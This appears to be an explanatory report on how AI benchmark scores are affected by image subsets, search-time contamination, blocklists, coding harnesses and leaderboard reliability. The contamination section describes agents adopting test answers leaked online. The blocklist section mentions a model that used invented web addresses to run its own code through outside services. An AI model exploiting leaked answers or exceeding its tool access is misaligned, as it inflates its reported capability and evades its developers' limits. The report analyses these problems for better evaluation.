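Of the 2,500 questions, 2,158 have no image. Developers of text-only models report scores on this subset because their models cannot process the images in the other 342. Phan and colleagues did the same for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which have the two highest scores in their main table. They marked both with an asterisk and published text-only scores for all the models so that readers could compare them on the same questions.

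The subset tends to be easier. Zoom lists four systems with a score on each version, which makes it possible to estimate how they did on the image questions:

image score = (2,500 × full score − 2,158 × text-only score) ÷ 342

| System | Text-only | Full exam | Estimated image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 Thinking | 55.5% | 54.0% | 45% |
| Zoom Federated AI | 55.2% | 53.0% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 51.8% | 50.2% | 40% |
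| Grok 4 Heavy | 50.7% | 44.4% | 5% |

Leaving out the questions with images raises the score by about 2 points for three of the systems and by more than 6 for Grok 4 Heavy, so no fixed correction can turn a text-only score into a full one. Grok 4 Heavy's estimated score on the image questions, 5%, is so low that it either could hardly use the images or ran under different settings for its two scores.

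Comparing scores from different versions of the exam can reverse a ranking. On the text-only questions, Kimi K2.6 scores 55.5% and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 scores 54.7%. But Kimi scores 54.0% on the full exam, so comparing that with GLM's text-only score would put GLM ahead. Counting every image question as wrong would give GLM about 47% on the full exam. That figure could help a buyer whose work involves images, but it would be a poor measure of how much GLM knows. The same problem arises with video.

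Zoom keeps the versions in separate tables, but a score may still be in the wrong one. Its full-exam table lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 45.1%, although the preview version of that model could not process images. The score may belong in the text-only table, or the model may have answered the image questions without seeing the images.

### When a model finds the exam online

A browsing model can also find the exam itself, because the questions and answers are public and people have copied them to data repositories, papers, blogs and study sites. Researchers call it search-time contamination when a model finds a test's questions or answers online during the test. This favours browsing models because a closed-book model can't look up the answer, although the question may have been in its training data.

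*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A deep research agent searches many times, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. The researchers worked mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, because they could inspect every search and page visit. They gave it six sets of medical and scientific questions, including 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Auditors had already removed faulty and ambiguous questions from that set.

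The study distinguishes three kinds of leak:

- In a metadata leak, the search results include a site that often hosts test questions, or an address containing the benchmark's name. The researchers found these by matching web addresses.
- In a question leak, the agent opens a page with the question's wording or its source text but no answer. They found these by measuring how much of the wording overlapped.
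- In an answer leak, the page contains both the question and the correct answer. They had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the pages and identify these.

| Test | Questions | Questions with an answer leak | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 42 (8%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
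| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (subset) | 149 | 3 (2%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Once the agent saw a leaked answer, it usually adopted it. On MedQA, its current answer was correct in 8% of cases when the leak appeared and in 90% one step later. The 8% is partly an artefact, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer. Metadata leaks had no consistent effect. The agent scored higher on questions with these leaks in four of the tests and lower in the other two.

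Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated the score on the exam questions by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 questions with no leak of any kind, 20.8%. The comparison assumes that those 77 questions are as hard as the rest, most of which had only a metadata leak.

The answer leaks support a smaller estimate. The agent got all three affected questions right. If it had missed them, its score would have been 22.8%, or 2 points lower. Search added 9.4 points in total, so the detected leaks account for at most about a fifth of the gain. The true share may be somewhat higher because the detector misses some leaks. It found 83% of them in a check against human labels on Medbullets. The MedXpertQA results also suggest that search mostly helps in legitimate ways, since the score rose by 12 points although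 only 1% of the questions had an answer leak.

Commercial agents differ widely in how often they find leaked answers. In a test on 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. Step Deep Research did so for 9, and Valyu for none. Step's search may favour Chinese-language sources, while Valyu appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed. But on questions made from PubMed articles, Valyu's leakage rate was at least 65%. Leakage therefore depends on whether an agent's search engine covers the sources where a test's questions appear.

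A high leakage rate does not always raise scores much. Gemini scored 99% on the MedQA questions with search and 97% without it, so leaked answers could raise its score only slightly. Leaks inflate scores most on hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, where a model would otherwise get many questions wrong.

### Blocked sites, transcript reviews and private questions

To keep Claude from looking up answers, Anthropic blocks more than 70 sites and pages known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when Claude fetches pages. The list includes Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, the homework site Course Hero, an online archive, and a translation service that could display a blocked page under another address. Claude Opus 5 then reads every transcript and flags cases where the tested model seems to have found an answer on a site about the exam. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as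 wrong, which can be too strict if the model would have solved the question anyway.

Claude also can't fetch an address unless it has already appeared in its search results or on a page it has read. Anthropic adopted this rule for security, after finding that a model could use invented addresses to run its own code through outside web services. The rule also stops a model from reaching a page with the answers by guessing its address.

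With-tools scores are harder to compare when developers use different blocklists. Suppose two equally good models take the exam, and one developer blocks only Hugging Face while the other blocks every known copy. If the first model finds answers elsewhere to 50 questions it would otherwise have missed, it gains 2 points, which is more than Fable 5.1's with-tools lead over Opus 5. But a long blocklist can also cut a model off from legitimate material on Hugging Face and in online archives that could help it solve a question.

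Zoom puts a badge on systems whose developers mention filtering, and 29 of the 39 entries in its full-exam table have one. It warns that the badge does not guarantee good filtering, and that developers of systems without one may still have filtered. Reported scores can also differ for the same model. Zoom lists Fable 5 at 64.5% with tools, a figure from the model's June launch, while Anthropic's September card gives 63.8%. The difference might be due to a changed blocklist or fetch tool, or to chance.

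Private questions need no blocklist, because a model cannot find them online. Phan and colleagues kept a private set to check whether developers had fitted their models to the public questions. Testing a browsing model on both sets could also help show how much it gains from leaks. But private questions may not stay private when testers run a commercial model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private games.

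### Giving every model the same search tool

Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents. The organisers could then remove copies of the test from that collection. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes experiments of this kind. One gives several models the same search harness, with equal limits on context and the number of attempts, and compares their scores with and without tools.

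On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. These are pass@4 scores, which count a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 76% chance of at least one success in four, so these scores can't be compared with Anthropic's averages.

Giving models the same search tool does not separate their skill at searching from what they already know. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web research questions, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%. Their final scores are close, but search contributed far more to DeepSeek's. *LiveBrowseComp* finds that more than half of the models' search queries came from their own guesses, not from leads in the pages they had read. A model that knows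 more can make better guesses and use search to confirm them.

This dependence becomes a problem when the shared tool is poor. In a further experiment, the models searched a fixed collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than with no search, and their average pass@4 score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, which had the highest closed-book score, lost the most, falling from 44.5% to 8.0%. No real search engine is likely to be this bad, but the result suggests that a weak shared tool could make a knowledgeable model look little better than its rivals.

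A shared search tool may also use commands that a model wasn't trained on. An engine that covers mainly English pages could hurt a model that tends to search in Chinese. A company with an excellent search engine loses that advantage in the comparison, although it would matter to a buyer. Testers could reduce the problem by running each model separately with the shared tool and with its developer's own, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

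To measure search more directly, testers can ask about events too recent for the models to know about. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Every model scored below 2% without tools, so nearly all of a with-tools score comes from searching. Scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and a model's rank on older tests did not reliably predict its rank on this one. The new questions were probably not much harder, since people needed about as much effort to solve them as BrowseComp's. The test will need new questions to keep working, because the researchers published the current ones on Hugging Face and later models will learn about the events in training.

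## Coding leaderboards: a shared harness or each company's own

A model can take Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but to repair software it has to open files and run commands. Every score on a software repair test therefore comes from a model running in some harness. Testers can give all models the same harness or run each one in its company's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

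### How a coding agent takes the test

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro come from real software projects. The agent receives a copy of the project and a description of a fault or a missing feature. It searches the code, edits files, runs any checks it chooses and submits a patch, a list of changes to the code. The testers' software applies the patch and runs a set of tests. The agent solves the task if the tests that used to fail now pass and the rest of the program still works.

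Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line on a prepared machine and a goal, such as getting a broken server to run. Scripts then check the state of the machine. Scores from different versions of the benchmark, such as 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, are not comparable. Terminal-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench Science are separate sets of tasks.

Several parts of the harness can change the result on either test.

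| Part of the harness | What its developers decide | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| File editing | Whether the model rewrites a whole file or names the exact text to replace | A model that gets the format wrong changes nothing |
| Running tests | Whether the agent must check its work before submitting | An agent may submit a patch whose faults a quick test would have exposed |
| Context handling | Which files and earlier results stay in view during a long task | An agent may lose track of a cause it has already found |
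| Retries | What happens after a command fails | One bad command may end the run, or the agent may get an explanation and another try |
| Limits | How many steps, how much time and how much money each task gets | A slow agent may run out before it finishes |

Zhang and colleagues list cases in which developers changed parts of the harness but kept the same model. One developer's new editing format raised coding scores about tenfold, so the starting scores must have been about 10% or less. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another team raised its score from 52.8% to 66.5% with a new prompt, extra software between the model and its tools, and checks on finished work. When the web company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Developers are more likely to publish changes that worked, so these cases show how large the effect can be but don't establish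 its typical size.

Limits and errors can affect scores as much as tools do. nilenso's *Reference Tables* break down 730 SWE-bench Pro runs each by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Claude solved 319 tasks (43.7%) and GPT-5 solved 265 (36.3%). But an error ended 107 of GPT-5's runs before the agent had submitted anything, compared with 12 of Claude's. Counting only the runs with a submission, Claude solved 44.4% and GPT-5 solved 42.5%, so the gap shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.9. This calculation may overstate GPT-5's performance, since its unfinished runs may have been on harder tasks. A tester who wants to know which model writes better patches should check why those 107 runs stopped.

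### The same model in different harnesses

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness from Scale AI, which created the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues take both figures from a leaderboard that the company Morph compiled. On the same leaderboard, the six leading models in Scale's harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Switching to Claude Code therefore raised Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of those six scores.

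The choice of harness also affects how fast models seem to improve. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), Anthropic reported in June that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's own harness. That is 34 points above what Opus 4.5 scored in Scale's harness and 25 points above what it scored in Claude Code. The 25-point gap is the better estimate of progress, because both scores come from a harness that Anthropic built for its own models.

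Morph also reports that MiniMax 2.5 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with the addition of one tool, WarpGrep, a subagent that searches the code for the main agent. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that harnesses help some models more than others, but they also report that WarpGrep added between 2.1 and 2.2 points across models. Gains that similar can reverse a ranking only if the two models were already within about a tenth of a point of each other, which would make the reversal trivial, or if only one of them had the tool, which would make the comparison unequal. Morph also makes WarpGrep, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

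Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It added that harnesses matter most for weaker models. But they can still matter a lot for newer, stronger ones. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models of 2026, lost 27 points when Li and colleagues moved it from OpenHands to PI.

Vats and Golev found much smaller differences in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model's pass rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. Only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a real difference of several points.

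*Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also got similar scores for GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different harnesses. Anthropic reported 64.7% in Terminus-2, while OpenAI reported 64.0% in Codex. One explanation for the mixed evidence is that competent harnesses often give similar results unless one has a feature that lowers a particular model's score. A tester can't tell in advance which combinations of model and harness will have this problem.

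### Separating the harness from the model

A tester can measure both effects at once by running several models in several harnesses and comparing the averages. Zhang and colleagues did this with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Their minimal harness had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long record. The improved one compressed the record and retried failed commands. The full one also made the agent check each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The averages in this table are calculated from their scores.

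| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Harness's average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The harness averages span 10 points and the model averages less than 2. If the two effects simply added up, each score would be:

expected score = model's average + harness's average − overall average

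For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, this gives about 63%. Its actual score was 65.5%, about 2 points higher than the averages predict. Kimi K2.6 scored about 2 points lower than predicted in the same harness. These differences between actual and predicted scores are the model-harness interaction.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. That ratio depends heavily on their choice of three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Including a much weaker model would have lowered the ratio, and they don't claim that it holds generally. A different model came first in each harness, but Kimi's lead in the improved harness was half a point, or one run in 200.

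Most models on public leaderboards appear in only a few harnesses, so an analyst has to rely on overlaps. If one model has run in harnesses X and Y, and another in Y and Z, their results help to place all three harnesses on one scale. *How good is your harness?* uses a statistical method to attribute the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to models and harnesses. It estimates that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. This supports Zhang and colleagues' findings with a broader set of entries. But teams choose which combinations to submit, so a leaderboard probably contains few of the bad pairings that a controlled experiment would reveal.

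### Tokens and price

Harnesses with similar pass rates can differ widely in how many tokens they use. In the study by Vats and Golev, the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses. At that ratio, one harness could use 50,000 tokens for each task it solves and another 2 million, but a leaderboard that shows only pass rates would place them close together if they solved a similar share of tasks.

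Each harness also had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. Goose runs failed mostly through faulty reasoning. OpenHands runs tended to fail at checking the work or run out of turns, and OpenCode runs tended to idle or run out of time. Idle turns use tokens and keep the developer waiting.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed both price and accuracy for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in more than one harness. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch would lower the price as much as roughly two years of progress.

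They also asked whether the model or the harness explains more of the variation in accuracy. They first predicted accuracy from the price of a run and its benchmark, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. However, most of the specialised harnesses ran on only one benchmark, and their developers may have fitted them to it. Some of the gains attributed to harnesses could therefore disappear on new tasks.

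### The case for one minimal harness

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in one harness on tasks that include office work, video, programming and conversations with a simulated client. The harness offers a command line, file editing, search and a few other tools. Its published source contains no prompt, retry rule or other code that applies to only one model.

They decided against products such as Claude Code because those harnesses differ in their tools and retry rules, so a score would partly reflect the company's engineering. Products also change. If Anthropic updates Claude Code in October, nobody may be able to reproduce a September score, and a new model's higher score might come from the update. A simple harness that stays the same avoids both problems. SWE-bench testers use one called mini-swe-agent for the same purpose.

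A shared harness can still favour one company's models. Ye and colleagues drew some inspiration for theirs from Claude Code, but they give two reasons to think that it does not favour Claude models.

Claude does not come first on every measure, but this is weak evidence that the harness doesn't favour it, because the other models' leads are tiny. GPT-5.4 solved 25.7% of multimodal tasks in all three attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24.8%, a difference of one task out of 101. On the largest group, 161 general tasks, Claude models led on every measure. The ranking alone also can't show whether the harness favours a model, because a strong model could lead in a neutral harness and a weak one could trail in a harness that favours it.

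The other, more direct reason comes from Ye and colleagues' count of how often the harness rejected a tool request for incorrect formatting. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four models from other companies had lower rates than Opus, so the format does not seem to be tailored to Claude. But the average for all 14 models was 3.3%, so some had more trouble than either Claude model. A correctly formatted request can also be a poor use of the tool. A better test would be to run a few of the models in a second harness and see whether Claude's lead shrinks.

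### The case for each company's own harness

A company can train its model inside its own product to teach it the product's commands and conventions. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could do this with Claude and Claude Code while also adjusting Claude Code to the model's strengths. They found that the pair did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but they can't show from their data that joint training was the reason. If it was, a shared harness would measure the model without tools it had learned to rely on, much as ARC Prize's Standard harness leaves out memory tools.

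Tuning a harness to one model can also make it worse for others. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that was built around one model and scored lower with another. Even a shared harness may give an advantage to models that resemble the ones its developers used for testing.

Many programmers work in products like Claude Code, and for them Claude's score in mini-swe-agent is only an indirect guide to the performance they will get. Epoch AI says that anyone assessing the frontier of capability needs such products.

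But companies' own harnesses are a poor way to find out which model is better, because the model and the harness change together. They also don't always give a model its best conditions, as Li and colleagues found with Codex and GPT-6 Astra. As with search tools, a tester who can afford it should publish scores from both set-ups, with their costs. Buyers could then see what the product adds, and researchers could see when a model performs poorly with the shared tools.

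### The coding scores in OpenAI's launch table

Launch tables often mix the two approaches. A table published by R&D World (2026) in June lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 "with Codex CLI" and Claude Fable 5 at 84.3% with no harness named. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the scores in four launches from early September and found that companies had combined results from their own tests with figures from rivals and public leaderboards. Copying a figure is reasonable if the test conditions match. But a company may test its new model in the latest harness at the highest reasoning setting while copying an older or less favourable result for a rival.

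OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, one of the four, lists the highest score at any reasoning setting and does not name the harnesses used for competitors' coding scores. These are its main coding rows, plus Terminal-Bench Science, which OpenAI lists under academic tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 37.3% |
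| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 60.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 47.5% |
| Internal database migration | 63.9% | 57.8% | – | 50.3% | 42.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 52.6% | 30.0% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | – | 68.1 | 67.2 | 65.1 |

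Marie noticed that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 figures for the Claude models and Sol repeated those in Anthropic's launch table. OpenAI's table now has slightly different figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5, but the 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and the 37.3% for Sol still match. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points. Li and colleagues found that changing the harness on tasks from this benchmark moved Astra's score by 11 points and Opus 5's by 27, so a 2.1-point lead doesn't show which model is better. Astra's 20.6-point lead over Sol is more likely to reflect a real improvement, though its size may depend on the harness.

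DeepSWE looks fairer because its developers run every model on mini-swe-agent, according to *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, but launch tables don't necessarily use the developers' results. Marie found that Fable 5.1's 67.4% matches Anthropic's system card, while Google and Meta took their rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. Astra, Opus 5 and Sol are within 1.4 points of each other, nearly a tie even if they all used the same harness. Fable 5.1 scored lower than the older Fable 5, but a buyer would need to know how Anthropic ran it before concluding that the new model is worse.

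For the two FrontierCode rows, OpenAI added instructions to Astra's prompt to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. The instructions resemble part of the prompt in Codex. OpenAI says it did not optimise them for the test, but they describe the "clean, mergeable code" it wanted from the model. OpenAI's footnote mentions the instructions only for Astra, so they may account for some of its lead over Sol, which is 3.9 points on one row and 5.8 on the other. Even with the instructions, Astra scored slightly below Fable 5 on both rows.

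The database migration tasks are OpenAI's own. Outsiders can't check whether the harness suited Claude, so Astra's 6-point lead over Fable 5.1 needs independent confirmation.

The Terminal-Bench Science row seems to combine different set-ups even for models from one company. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, lists Anthropic's results as 52.6% for Fable 5.1, 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5. It also reports that Opus 5 scores 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which runs the model in Claude Code. OpenAI's row uses Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 but the leaderboard's for Opus 5. The mixture matters little here because the two Opus 5 results are only a point apart. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 12 points, about twice the combined standard error if Astra's score is as uncertain as the others. The lead is probably real, but a poorly matched harness could account for part of it.

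The last row compares whole systems by a consistent rule. Artificial Analysis ran Astra in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It describes Astra, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as about equal, and puts Fable 5.1 first with 70, a score missing from OpenAI's table. The row is also the best comparison between Astra and Sol, because Artificial Analysis tested both in Codex. Astra leads by only 2 points there, far less than on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it used about a third as many tokens as Sol. It also cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5 for the same score. For a programmer choosing between Codex and Claude Code, that price difference is better supported than the small leads in the rows above.

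## How reliably agent leaderboards rank models

Most people who read an agent leaderboard have to trust its ranking, so they need to know whether it would hold in another harness or on new tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes shared software that runs agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines. The first set of results came from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. In most of their comparisons, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy.

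In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 harnesses, counting one network at two reasoning settings as two models. The runs cover nine benchmarks, with tasks that include web errands, software repair, airline customer service, scientific programming and olympiad programming problems. On most of the benchmarks, some models ran in a general-purpose harness and some in a harness built for that benchmark.

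Many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing. Only nine models ran on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark. On USACO, the olympiad benchmark, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses.

### Signal and error

Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people. When several examiners mark pupils' essays on several questions, marks differ because some pupils write better, some questions are harder and some examiners are stricter. A strict examiner who marks every pupil doesn't change their ranking, but an examiner who likes one pupil's style can, and so can a question that suits one pupil. On an agent leaderboard, the models correspond to the pupils, the tasks to the questions and the harnesses to the examiners.

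The theory splits the differences between results into parts and measures each part as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

| Source of variance | Example | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model does better across tasks and harnesses | The difference a model ranking should capture |
| Task | A task is hard for every model | None, if all models get the same tasks |
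| Harness | A harness helps every model equally | None, if all models use the same harness |
| Model × task | A model is unusually good at one task | Can change it, but averages out over many tasks |
| Model × harness | A harness suits one model unusually well | Can change it, and averages out only over many harnesses |
| Task × harness | A harness helps every model with one task | None, if all models share tasks and harness |
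| Residual | Luck in a single run, and anything the other rows miss | Can change it, but averages out over many runs |

Whether the model × harness interaction counts as signal or error depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to rank. In the calculator example, model A solved 63 word problems without a calculator and 90 with one, while model B solved 72 and 80. Averaged over both conditions, A scores 76.5 and B scores 76, a difference of half a point. With the calculator, A leads by 10 points, of which 9.5 come from the interaction. Without it, the interaction favors B by the same 9.5 points, so B leads by 9.

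The 9.5 points are signal for a buyer choosing between finished systems, because the calculator comes with the product. But if a researcher wants to know which model is better regardless of tools, the points are error, because they would change sign in the other condition. *AI Cartography* (2026), which applies the theory to six AI benchmarks, likewise defines "true" and "error" variance by the decision the scores are meant to support.

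### The formula and an invented example

Hardy and colleagues calculate the reliability of a model ranking as follows, where V stands for variance:

model reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × task)/tasks + V(model × harness)/harnesses + V(residual)/(tasks × harnesses)]

The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the differences between models' scores that would persist across new tasks and harnesses of the same kind. Its square root is the correlation between the measured scores and the scores the models would average across all such tasks and harnesses.

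Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in the formula on the log-odds scale, where going from a 50% to a 73% chance of success is one step, and so is going from 73% to 88%. On this scale, the luck in a single pass-or-fail result has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

Suppose the first three variances in the formula are all 1, an invented value, and the residual is 3.29. A tester can run each model up to 100 times, either all in one harness or spread over four.

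| Design | Model × task | Model × harness | Residual | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks in one harness | 0.01 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.49 |
| 25 tasks in each of four harnesses | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 tasks in one harness | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

In the first design, the denominator is 1 + 0.01 + 1 + 0.033, and almost all the error comes from the interaction between models and the one harness. Spreading the same number of runs over four harnesses cuts that error to a quarter. This leaves fewer tasks, but that adds only 0.03 to the denominator, so reliability rises to 0.76. Running ten thousand tasks in one harness costs a hundred times as much and barely helps, because every run repeats the same advantage for the models that suit that harness.

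To rank systems instead, the harness variance and the interaction move to the signal side:

system reliability = S ÷ [S + (V(model × task) + V(task × harness) + V(residual))/tasks]

Here S is V(model) + V(harness) + V(model × harness). If all three variances are 1, the first design's system reliability is 3 ÷ 3.053, or 0.98. The same 100 runs per system would therefore rank systems almost perfectly but models poorly.

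### Results for the nine benchmarks

The real leaderboard shows a similar gap. The last column below estimates how reliable the model ranking would be with unlimited tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
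| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across the leaderboards, system reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 and model reliability from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web ranks models far less reliably than CORE-Bench Hard, even though it has 300 tasks, more than six times as many.

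Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two harnesses would agree on the order of models, with values from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are not separate evidence from their model reliability figures, because the two formulas are nearly the same when each model runs in one harness, and their published variances reproduce the model reliability figures on that assumption.

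If the figures do describe a single harness, the formula also predicts that adding a second would raise model reliability on GAIA from 0.32 to nearly 0.5, while using unlimited tasks in one harness would raise it by less than 0.01.

In Hardy and colleagues' analysis of all nine benchmarks, the model accounted for only about 3% of the variance in individual results. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks and between tasks accounted for about 60%, but these do not affect the order of models that attempt the same tasks. The analysis could not establish whether models or harnesses differ more overall. It gave an 84% probability that the harness affects which tasks an agent solves more than the model does. Two harnesses can therefore have similar total scores while solving different tasks.

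A benchmark can rank models reliably without scoring them reliably. A harness that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, but it could push them all below a pass mark. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, with reliability close to zero on several. They conclude that these benchmarks can't support decisions that depend on a model reaching a fixed score.

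### How far to trust these estimates

The main weakness is that two or three harnesses are very few for estimating how much harnesses vary. Estimating the interaction between model and harness also depends on models that ran in more than one harness, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, with 24 models and 26 model-harness pairs, has only two. The statistical method fills such gaps with mild assumptions about how large each variance is likely to be, and the resulting intervals are wide. For agreement between harnesses, the 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. These two benchmarks probably differ, but the exact order of the benchmarks in the middle of the table means little. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has the same problem with a composite safety score, whose reliability could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.88.

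The estimates also depend on which models are compared. If the models in the invented example were half as far apart, V(model) would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the reliability of 100 tasks in one harness would drop from 0.49 to 0.19, even with the same test. A benchmark may therefore separate strong models from weak ones but fail to rank the leaders reliably. For this reason, Hardy and colleagues describe their figures as properties of the current leaderboard and the models on it, and advise testers to recalculate them as new models arrive.

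The formula estimates a model's average performance across harnesses as if they were drawn at random, but nobody picks a harness at random. A developer who plans to find the best harness for each model has little interest in an average that includes mediocre ones. This is a fair objection to using the formula for best-conditions comparisons, which need a different calculation. It is a weaker objection to the warning about single-harness leaderboards, because a model that wins in one harness may not win in the harnesses that suit its rivals best.

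The finding about unlimited tasks follows partly from the formula, since any model-harness interaction puts a ceiling on reliability that more tasks can't raise. Data are needed to estimate how low that ceiling is, and the shortage of harnesses weakens this estimate most.

### Spreading the budget over several benchmarks

Adding benchmarks can help when the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general. If a model happens to suit one benchmark, that advantage counts in full on a leaderboard with only that benchmark, but shrinks to a ninth in an average over nine. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

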